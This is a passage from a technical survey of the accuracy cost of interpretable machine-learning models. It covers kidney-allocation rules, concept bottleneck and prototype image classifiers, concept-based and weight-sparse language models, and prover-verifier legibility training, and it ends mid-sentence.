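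The models estimate the probability *p* that one of the first 100 patients will accept the kidney. Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to keeping a kidney in the standard order when none of those patients would take it, and 0.5 to moving it out when one of them would. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − *p* for keeping it and 0.5*p* for moving it, so keeping it is better when *p* is above two thirds.

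Two interpretable models, a CART tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, each estimate *p*. Each model recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval for *p* lies on one side of two thirds, and otherwise abstains. If one model abstains, the system follows the other. If both abstain or their recommendations conflict, the system defers the decision, ideally to a human expert, though the study used XGBoost instead.

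In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the rules decided 93.5% of cases. The hybrid of rules and XGBoost was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and its average penalty per decision was 9.1% higher (0.143 compared with 0.131). Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, the hybrid flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079.

| Who recommended an action | Share of kidneys (%) | Average cost, rules | Average cost, XGBoost |
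|---|---|---|---|
| Both interpretable models | 79.4 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree | 7.8 | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set | 6.4 | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5 | – | 0.202 |

About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one interpretable model made a recommendation. If the system had deferred these to XGBoost as well, the rules would have decided 79.4% of cases, and the extra cost would have fallen from 9.1% to between 3% and 4%. These figures depend on the chosen costs, and because XGBoost replaced the expert, they don't show how well people would handle the deferred kidneys.

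The readable rules also let people question past practice. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys, according to recent studies, often last as well as those from other donors. Doctors have not yet reviewed these recommendations. If the recommendations are right, some of XGBoost's advantage may come from predicting refusals that patients and doctors should not have made. A rule that corrected this mistake would look less accurate on the historical records.

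## Image classifiers that reason through named concepts or example parts

A single pixel means nothing to a person, so an interpretable image classifier has to learn features that people can understand before it can predict from them. Researchers have mainly tried two kinds of features, named concepts such as "black wings" and example parts from training images. In both designs, a neural network that people can't interpret still turns the pixels into features, so people can follow only the step from the features to the prediction.

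### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The first, *g*, takes an image *x* and outputs a value for each named concept. The second, *f*, receives only those values and outputs the label:

prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept. Every training image then needs concept labels *c* as well as the correct answer *y*. Joint training minimises two losses over all the training images:

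Σ [ *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ) ].

The first loss measures the error in the final label, and the second measures the error in each concept *j*. λ sets the weight of the concept errors. At λ = 0 the units are not trained to match their named concepts, and the network is an ordinary black box. Researchers can also train the parts separately, with *f* learning from the true concept values.

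A user can change a concept's value after training. Suppose the network detects a bone spur on a knee x-ray and predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the spur is only a flaw in the image can set "bone spur" to zero, and the network recalculates the arthritis grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. On knee x-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. When λ was very small, however, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar simulation on photographs of 200 bird species, in which accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but also made 10% of the right ones wrong.

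Real users are less thorough than simulated ones, but they do respond to mistakes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that participants changed a concept were about a fifth as high when the network had detected the concepts correctly as when it had not. Experts in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) made only about half of their changes to correct errors, and the rest to see how the model responded.

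### What a missing concept costs

American crows and common ravens are both black, but in flight a crow's tail is fan-shaped and a raven's is wedge-shaped. Suppose a bottleneck's list of concepts includes colours but no tail shapes. The correct concept values are identical for both birds, so *f* has to give both the same answer. With 100 photographs of each species, it can get at most 100 of the 200 right, however much data it learns from. A black box can use the tail shape, and if it gets 180 right, the bottleneck is at least 40 percentage points less accurate on these two species.

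This is approximation error. Adding "wedge-shaped tail" to the list would remove it, but someone has to think of that concept and label it in the training photographs.

### How accuracy returns and information leaks

Designers can also recover the accuracy by letting the model use information outside the named concepts. One way is to add a side channel, which carries information from the image directly to the final prediction. Another is to use a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one value. Either design can pass on the shape of a bird's tail without naming it. The user then loses some control, since changing "black wings" does not change the other information passed on about the bird.

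A plain bottleneck can leak too, because its concept values are usually decimals. If *g* outputs 0.97 for "black wings" on crows and 0.93 on ravens, *f* can separate the species by the second decimal place. A user who reads "black wings: yes" would not know. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this as task leakage: the predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

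max(0, [*I*(predicted concept, label) − *I*(true concept, label)] / *H*(label)),

where *I* is the information that one quantity gives about another and *H* is the total uncertainty about the label. In the example, the true value of "black wings" says nothing about which of the two species is in the photograph, while the predicted value settles it. The leakage of that concept is therefore 1. If nine other concepts leaked nothing, the average would be 0.1.

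*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found average leakage of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model. Another design scored almost zero only because it predicted the label from the image instead of its concepts, so a low score doesn't prove that the concepts determine the prediction.

In a different test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concepts. With ten classes, a network that relied on their meaning should then be right only 10% of the time. The paper also finds strong leakage in a "label-free" bottleneck, which doesn't need human concept labels.

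Rounding every concept score to yes or no stops extra information from leaking through the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this a hard bottleneck. Rounding would also make the crow and the raven indistinguishable again.

### Mixtures of concept experts

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, keep the named concepts but allow several formulas for combining them. Each formula, or "expert", may be a weighted sum or a short equation, and a separate network, the selector, selects one based on the image. The table shows accuracy on the bird photographs and on a collection of 50 kinds of animal, first with all the available concepts and then with a shortened list (22 instead of 112 for the birds).

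| Images and concepts | Black box (%) | Plain bottleneck (%) | Up to two weighted sums (%) | Concept embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full list | 81.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 81.8 |
| Birds, short list | 81.3 | 54.6 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| Animals, full list | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Animals, short list | 97.6 | 74.2 | 97.3 | 97.4 |

With the full list of concepts, the plain bottleneck loses no accuracy on animals and 13 points on birds. With a shorter list, it loses 23 points on animals and 27 on birds. A second formula recovers almost all of the loss on animals and about half of it on birds.

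The selector is itself a black box, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, so people can read every formula in the mixture but not why one was chosen. The selector could use the tail to send crows to one formula and ravens to another, without the tail appearing in either formula.

The kind of formula allowed also affects accuracy. In a test on pictures of a pendulum, the method found that the horizontal position was 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the angle. This formula has six parts, and its average error of 0.46 matches that of a small neural network with 706 parts. When the researchers allowed only addition and subtraction, the error rose to 3.80. As with the lamp and its two switches, the restriction reduced accuracy only when it excluded the right kind of formula.

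### Clarity

A bottleneck can also be accurate while using the wrong concepts. To detect this, Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities, each between 0 and 1. Sparsity (*S*) is the share of concepts the network leaves unused for an image. Precision (*P*) is the share of the used concepts that are really present, and *A* is the accuracy of the final label. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

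3*SPA* / (*PA* + *SA* + *SP*),

which stays low if any one of the three is low.

On the bird photographs, this time with 312 attributes, the most accurate network classified 83.2% correctly but had a Clarity of only 0.33. It used about 51 attributes per photograph, of which about eight were correct. The clearest network classified 77.5% correctly, had a Clarity of 0.72, and used about 11 attributes per photograph, of which about six were correct. On pictures of scenes, the most accurate network scored 65.1% with a Clarity of 0.23, and the clearest scored 56.4% with a Clarity of 0.51.

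Part of the difference comes from the training data. The most accurate bird network took its attribute scores from a general image-and-text model, while the clearest learned from human attribute labels. Among the networks that learned from human labels, the most accurate had a Clarity of 0.56 and scored 80.0%, only 2.5 points more than the clearest.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts that various networks had used and asked whether each classification was probably right. Average trust in a network correlated with its Clarity (0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94), but it did not rise with accuracy. Participants trusted lists that looked sensible, which does not mean they could spot a wrong prediction.

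### The original comparison

Koh and colleagues' earlier results were more favourable to bottlenecks. On the bird dataset, a standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time and a jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%. Training the two parts separately raised the error to 24%. The joint version used λ = 0.01, which gave concept errors little weight. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early study of leakage, used the same value and warned that its results depended heavily on that choice. Leakage may therefore have helped the joint model reach 19.9%.

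On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 of a grade compared with 0.441. It needed only a quarter of the data to match the standard network's accuracy.

In these comparisons, the bottleneck was trained with concept labels that the standard network did not have. Koh and colleagues also gave a black box the same labels by training it to predict the concepts as a side task. Its error was 16.2% on birds and 0.425 on x-rays. Compared with this black box, the bottleneck's error was 3.7 percentage points higher on birds and, as before, no higher on x-rays. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the list left out little that mattered for the grade.

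A bottleneck can also be more accurate than a standard network when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so a background was a less reliable clue to a concept than to a species.

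### Prototype networks

A prototype network needs no names for its features. It compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, so its explanation might be that one bird's tail looks like another's. ProtoPNet, which Rudin's group introduced in 2019, is the best-known design. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted it to mammograms, which are x-rays of the breast. A prediction takes four steps:

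1. The first layers convert the image into a grid of 14 × 14 cells and describe each cell with 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every cell with every prototype, which is also a list of 512 numbers. It converts the squared distance *d* between them into a similarity, log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)), where ε is tiny.
3. Each prototype's score is its highest similarity anywhere in the image. IAIA-BL averages the highest 5% instead.
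4. The last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each class.

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 1 gives 0.7 and a distance of 9 gives 0.1, so only close matches count for much. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so the user can look at the patch behind each score. But the network compares patches using 512 numbers it computes for each one, and a person may not see what the two patches have in common.

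### Reading mammograms

Mirai is a black-box model that uses mammograms to predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer within one to five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) noticed that Mirai predicted low risk whenever they replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, even if there was a visible lesion. Mirai evidently relied on differences between the breasts.

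They built AsymMirai around that one concept. It keeps the design of Mirai's first layers, finds the place where the left and right breasts differ most, and turns the size of that difference into a risk score. A box on the image marks that place. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a woman who develops cancer above one who does not. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Patients | Years ahead | Mirai (%) | AsymMirai (%) | Gap (points) |
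|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Emory | 1–5, average | 74.0 | 65.7 | 8.3 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Cedars-Sinai | 1–5, average | 64.7 | 58.7 | 6.0 |
| Donnelly and colleagues, 2024 | Emory | 1 | 84 | 79 | 5 |
| Donnelly and colleagues, 2024 | Emory | 5 | 71 | 66 | 5 |

Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar, but the differences were statistically significant. At five years, AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The newer and larger gaps come from *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026), in which Ding, Su and colleagues were testing their own rival black box and had only 248 examinations from Cedars-Sinai. Their network reached 81.7% and 72.8% on the two groups, 16 and 14 points above AsymMirai. It also used clinical information, which AsymMirai does not, so its lead may not come only from being a black box.

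AsymMirai's box helps radiologists find bad predictions. In some false alarms it marked an implant or a badly positioned breast, which a radiologist could recognise and discount, whereas Mirai gave no such warning.

IAIA-BL has an easier task because it classifies a mass that a radiologist has already found. It first scores how smooth, blurred or spiky the edge of the mass is, then uses those three scores to predict whether the mass is cancerous. When Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet, it was accurate but often matched tissue away from the mass. Only 51% of the area it relied on most was inside the mass. A radiologist then marked the relevant edges on 30 images, and the training penalised matches elsewhere. With this and other changes, that share rose to 94%.

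On 78 test images, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 95.1% for classifying the edge of a mass, compared with 94.7% for a black-box network and 91.1% for ProtoPNet. For predicting cancer on 75 images, the AUC was 84% for IAIA-BL, 87% for the black box and 91% for radiologists at Duke University. These samples are too small to establish a three-point difference in either direction. Some loss of accuracy in predicting cancer would be unsurprising, because the edge scores leave out the shape of the mass and the patient's age. The researchers also excluded masses with obscured edges, which were half of their collection.

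### Whether the claim carries over from tables

Rudin's literal claim, that an interpretable model is not necessarily less accurate, holds for images too, since the bottleneck models for animals and knee x-rays lost no accuracy. The broader claim that the loss is usually negligible does not hold for images. The loss was 13 points for birds, even with 112 named attributes, and at least five points for predicting breast cancer five years ahead.

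How accurate these classifiers can be depends largely on whether people can list the features that determine the answer. Radiologists have such a list for arthritis, but nobody has a complete one for a cancer that has not yet appeared. Unnamed channels can make up for an incomplete list, but the prediction then depends partly on information that no user can check. Even with a complete list, when the network outputs "bone spur", a radiologist still has to look at the x-ray to see whether it is right.

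## Language models built to be interpretable

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one with a high score. The strongest models do this with so many learned numbers, or weights, that nobody can read them as a formula. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Some researchers are trying to narrow it by training language models to be easier to read from the start, and have measured how this affects the models' predictions.

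### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs that applies the concept bottleneck to general text. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it predicts with the highest confidence. Most other language models write from left to right.

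For every blank, the main network condenses the surrounding text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. The last step turns this list into token scores by taking weighted sums. Guide Labs placed a concept module between the two. It contains 33,732 named concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing, and 101,196 unnamed ones that the model learns for itself. The module splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

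*h* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + ε.

*K*ᵢ is a list of 4,096 numbers that represents named concept *i*, and *k*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. *U*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ are the corresponding list and activity for unnamed concept *j*. The residual ε is the part that the concepts don't account for. Because the last step only takes weighted sums, every token's score splits into contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

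Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text reads "the borrower missed three" and the token "payments" gets a score of 9. Of that score, 3.5 might come from the named concept "consumer credit", 1.5 from the named concept "debt collection", 3 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to a token, so a patient reader could go through the whole list.

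The sum is always exact because the residual makes up any difference, and it would be exact even if the concepts were random. The three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the module does not change the scores while the residual is in place. Any loss of accuracy must come from training, which sometimes drops the residual at random and adds penalties to make the concepts match their labels. As in the image classifiers, the main network remains a black box, so a reader can see that consumer credit raised the score of "payments" but not how the network recognised that the text was about credit. Madsen and colleagues accept this, and claim interpretability only for specific questions about an output.

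One of those questions is which words in the prompt mattered. SHAP has to fill in a value for a missing feature, but Steerling was trained throughout on text with blanks, so a blank is a natural way to represent a missing word. The system can also retrieve training passages that resemble an answer, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the answer.

### What the residual is worth

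Guide Labs also trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in which the hidden state had to consist entirely of concepts. This version answered about 31% of the questions in HellaSwag correctly, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a passage, so guessing would score 25%. Removing the residual therefore erased almost half of the model's lead over guessing. It also made the model worse at predicting text throughout training, so Guide Labs kept the residual.

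This is the paper's most direct measurement of how much a strict bottleneck reduces performance. A stricter one would also remove the unnamed concepts, and would presumably reduce performance further.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 88% of Steerling's predictions, and 89% after they trained the model to follow instructions. They calculate this share from the sizes of the three parts of each score, counting named and unnamed concepts together, so a high share does not guarantee that a person can read most of the explanation. In the invented example, the share is 8 out of 9, or 89%, but named concepts contribute only 5 out of 9, or 56%.

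### Whether the names fit

The names come from an automatic pipeline called Atlas. A language model from the company Mistral wrote tags for 44 million short passages, and a clustering program grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning. The Mistral model then named the groups. After the researchers discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained. A smaller network then labelled all of Steerling's original training text with these concepts.

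To find out whether people recognise these concepts, the researchers selected 100 of them and listed the words most strongly associated with each. Nine people saw only the word lists. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, in 17% that the words were incoherent, and in the rest that they were borderline. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

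The automatic names were at least as good as human ones, although many of the word lists were unclear. But the participants judged words from the training text, not Steerling's behaviour. A concept could be sensibly named "consumer credit" and still respond to something else inside the trained model. Nobody in the study used the concepts to predict or check an answer.

For the trained model, Madsen and colleagues relied on scores they designed themselves. For one of these, a Mistral model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes most match the concept's name. Steerling averaged about 3.8 out of 5. The same Mistral model had named the concepts, so its ratings may reflect any misunderstandings that went into the names.

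Another score measures how well the module detects which named concepts are present. Steerling's average loss is 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. If ten of the 33,732 concepts applied to each passage, a module that gave every concept the same small probability would have an average loss of about 0.003.

The scores are still useful for comparing versions of the model. In one test on a smaller model, the researchers varied how long training replaced the module's guesses with the correct concept labels. When they phased out the replacement completely, the match between concepts and names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6, but the model predicted text equally well. The better match therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test. A developer who tracked only accuracy would also not notice that the concepts matched their names less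 well.

A user can also strengthen a concept in the module to push the text towards a topic. On a late version of the model, this put more of the concept into the text than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing got worse. The module scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of topic and quality, while the prompt scored 1.16. Further training raised the module's score to 1.15, about the same as the prompt's score before that training.

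### The scaling test

The paper's main claim is that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with model size. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They measured loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens that actually occur, and fitted curves to show how it falls as training computation increases.

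| Type of model | Concept module | Fall in loss with ten times the compute (%) | Estimated lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | No | 13 | 1.86 |
| Left-to-right | Yes | 15 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | No | 11 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion | Yes | 15 | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the module's effect as a "small, fixed" offset, but the offset is in the exponents of the curves, which set how steeply loss falls. Curves with different exponents do not stay the same distance apart. Taken literally, these exponents would mean that models with the module improve faster and eventually overtake those without it.

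Madsen and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation. The module has roughly the same number of concepts whatever the size of the network, so it makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling. As a result, most of the smallest model's computation goes into concepts it can hardly use. Small models with the module therefore start at a large disadvantage, and their curve is steep because that disadvantage shrinks as the network grows.

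The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Requiring a model to be interpretable cannot make text more predictable, so the much lower estimates for models with the module must result from the fitting. Those estimates also have wide margins of error.

If the small diffusion models with the module had kept improving at the rate in the table, a model trained with as much computation as Steerling would have had a loss of about 2.25. Steerling's loss was 2.72. A more flexible curve, which levels off, gave a much closer prediction of 2.61, though Steerling still did slightly worse.

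The test also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" mentioned in the paper. The small models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fiftyfold range, and models with and without the module overlap across only about a tenfold part of it. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest small model, but Guide Labs did not train a version without the module for comparison.

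The cost may still shrink with scale, since a module of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a larger model. That reasoning would not hold if the list of concepts also had to grow, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions.

### How good the finished model is

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The next table shows average scores on seven standard tests for the base models, and on a partly different set of six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

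| Model | Basic version (%) | Instruction version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is 6.2 points behind the six basic models' average of 57.8%, a relative gap of about 11%, which fits the paper's "within approximately 10%". It beats two of the six and is almost 16 points behind the best. Among the instruction versions, it is about 12 points behind the others' average of 45.4%, a relative gap of 26%.

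The models also differ in their training text, their design and how much computation they used, so neither gap measures the accuracy lost to interpretability. Some of Steerling's weaknesses were unrelated to concepts. Its first round of training included little mathematics or computer code, and towards the end it blanked out so much of the text that scores on general knowledge fell. A second round partly fixed these problems. A fair comparison would need another diffusion model with eight billion weights, trained on the same text in the same way but without the module.

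The other models in the table came out between 2023 and early 2025, and none is close to today's strongest. By 2025, the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations, more than a thousand times what Steerling used. Steerling's results show that a moderately capable language model can have a readable last step, but they provide little evidence about models that can do tasks that take a software engineer a day.

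### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling makes only the last step of a language model readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole computation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero and each unit has only a few connections.

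Training starts with a dense network. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the others to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Gao and colleagues trained all the models on Python code. To measure how interpretable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program looks for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can still do the task well. It replaces the output of each unit outside the circuit with that unit's average output. A circuit with fewer connections counts as more interpretable.

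Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which confirms that the model relied on it.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another registers which kind of mark opened it. A later part of the network copies that kind of mark to the end of the quotation. In another task, the model must close a list written in square brackets with either one bracket or two. The circuit measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised from this circuit that a long list would dilute the average. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models with similar abilities.

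Each of these readings took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. The number of connections is also only an indirect measure of how well people understand a circuit.

### A measured trade-off

Gao and colleagues trained models that varied in size and sparsity and plotted loss against circuit size. When the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. They measured this trade-off on models that share the same design and training data, whereas DARPA's chart has no units.

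The trade-off also depends on the network's size. When the researchers made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the predictions improved and the circuits got smaller. A larger network has more places for the same number of connections, so units don't have to share them as much. A larger model could therefore be more readable at the same loss.

Sparse models need more computation than dense models with the same loss. During training, the program still calculates an update for every weight, including the ones it will set to zero. Gao and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. Whether sparsity appears to reduce accuracy therefore depends on whether the comparison holds loss or computation fixed. At equal loss, the sparse model is easier to read and no less accurate,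 but a dense model trained with the same amount of computation would predict better.

So far, the method has worked only on small models. Gao and colleagues have not kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Steerling has eight billion weights. Gao's group has also tried, with preliminary results, training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with links that translate between the two, so that people could study the sparse model to understand the dense one. This would leave the dense model's accuracy unchanged, but it would again raise the question of whether the explanation matches the model.

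### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains how a model does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in another task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for weights that one short description could explain across all kinds of text.

In one method, researchers set a single weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 possible descriptions of those places, each as a small program. For example, one weight in a model trained on simple stories mattered mostly near words for speaking, such as "shouted".

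To test a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere, then restore it only where the description applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it in the described places cuts that increase to 0.002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves an increase of 0.009, those places recover 10%. A description passes if the described places recover at least 75% of the effect and the other places at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that are nearly always true.

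The next table shows the share of nonzero weights whose description passed when tested on new text, and the share whose description passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Passed on new text (%) | Passed reliably (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0 | 0.4 |

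The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same design. The share of weights with reliable descriptions was about six times as large in the sparse one. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. All four models are tiny by current standards; Pythia-70m, for example, has 70 million weights.

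### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They report that language models built according to their theory match equivalent opaque ones.

They start from an idealised user who has a fixed vocabulary and a limited capacity for reasoning. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions:

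- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept.
- The concepts settle the output, so nothing else about the input can change it.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through.

The second condition makes a bottleneck less accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, as with the crow and the raven. Steerling avoids this loss because it doesn't meet the condition. Its residual can change the output while every named concept stays the same.

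Barbiero and colleagues also include a residual model, and they set out conditions for shielding the interpretable part from the residual and for keeping the residual itself interpretable. If this works, it shows that accuracy and interpretability can sometimes go together. However, someone still has to supply a vocabulary that is rich enough for the task and small enough for a person to use, and the theory cannot guarantee that one exists. Matching an "equivalent" opaque model is also a weaker result than matching the strongest models available.

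### Solutions that people can check

Most users read a language model's answers and never look inside it, so a developer could also try to make its written reasoning easier to check. Madsen and colleagues warn that such reasoning may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. This matters less for a mathematics problem, because a reader can check each step without knowing how the model produced it.

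In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer to school mathematics problems can make its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained two models in a game. The smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, sometimes has to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and at other times incorrect ones that fool it. The verifier trains on both, so it gets harder to fool.

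As the game went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the solutions that the prover wrote when it was trying to be correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call a "legibility tax". Part of this loss may arise because one model has to do two jobs. A developer could instead train one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution clearly without changing the answer. That would preserve the first model's accuracy, but the rewritten steps might not reflect how that model reached its answer.

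These results come from problems with a definite right answer and steps that anyone who knows school mathematics can follow. If a language model advises a bank to refuse a loan, the loan officer can check whether its reasons are true and relevant, but she cannot determine from them whether the applicant would have repaid.

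## Whether users understand the models called interpretable

Most benchmarks of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability measure only accuracy. They calculate it to a tenth of a percentage point, but class a model as interpretable simply because it is a short tree or a sum of curves. Testing whether people understand such a model requires other methods, each of which can give misleading results.

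### Ways to measure understanding

The easiest way to measure interpretability, which requires no human participants, is to have a computer count the leaves of a tree or the terms in a formula and to treat a lower count as more interpretable. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) offers some support for this. Its exploratory study of 73 people found that the complexity of solutions to combinatorial problems was related to which solutions people preferred as interpretable. But a count leaves out what the parts mean, so a three-line score can rate as interpretable even if it is no use to a loan officer who doesn't know what its columns stand for.

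Rossberg and colleagues tried to measure users' understanding with a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand each column of a table. In a pilot with 54 people, the worst-rated column in a table of health measurements was "hearing (left)", probably because respondents did not know its scale. The researchers then trained models on the five columns that people understood best among the ten most predictive. These models were at most 1.5 points less accurate than models trained on the five most predictive columns, and in one of four comparisons they were slightly more accurate. The respondents were not the intended users of these models, and nobody has yet tested whether the resulting explanations are clearer.

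Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tests it in two ways. In forward simulation, a person might see a loan applicant's record and predict whether the model will approve the loan. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts what the model would do if the record were different, for example if the applicant had missed two payments. People can do well on such tests without understanding the model. If a bank's model approves 80% of applicants, someone who always answers "approve" is right 80% of the time. An experienced loan officer may also guess an accurate model's output just by judging the applicant.

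Researchers can also ask people which feature mattered most. The answers are easy to mark, but the question is ambiguous, since the feature that matters most across all applicants may be irrelevant to the applicant shown. A person can name the right feature without knowing whether it raises or lowers the risk.

Self-report, in which people rate their own understanding, is the most direct way to find out whether a model feels hard to use, but it is a poor guide to what people have understood. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, for example, data scientists felt confident about charts they had misread.

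A more realistic test is to have people use the model for a task. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), participants played resource managers at a fictional bicycle-sharing company and had to draw five useful insights from an additive model. Someone then has to judge how good the insights are.

### Two policy tasks

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured accuracy and understanding on the same two tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year of school, so that the school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect. For each task, the researchers recruited 168 people online who worked in the relevant field, either schools or property.

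They tested four systems:

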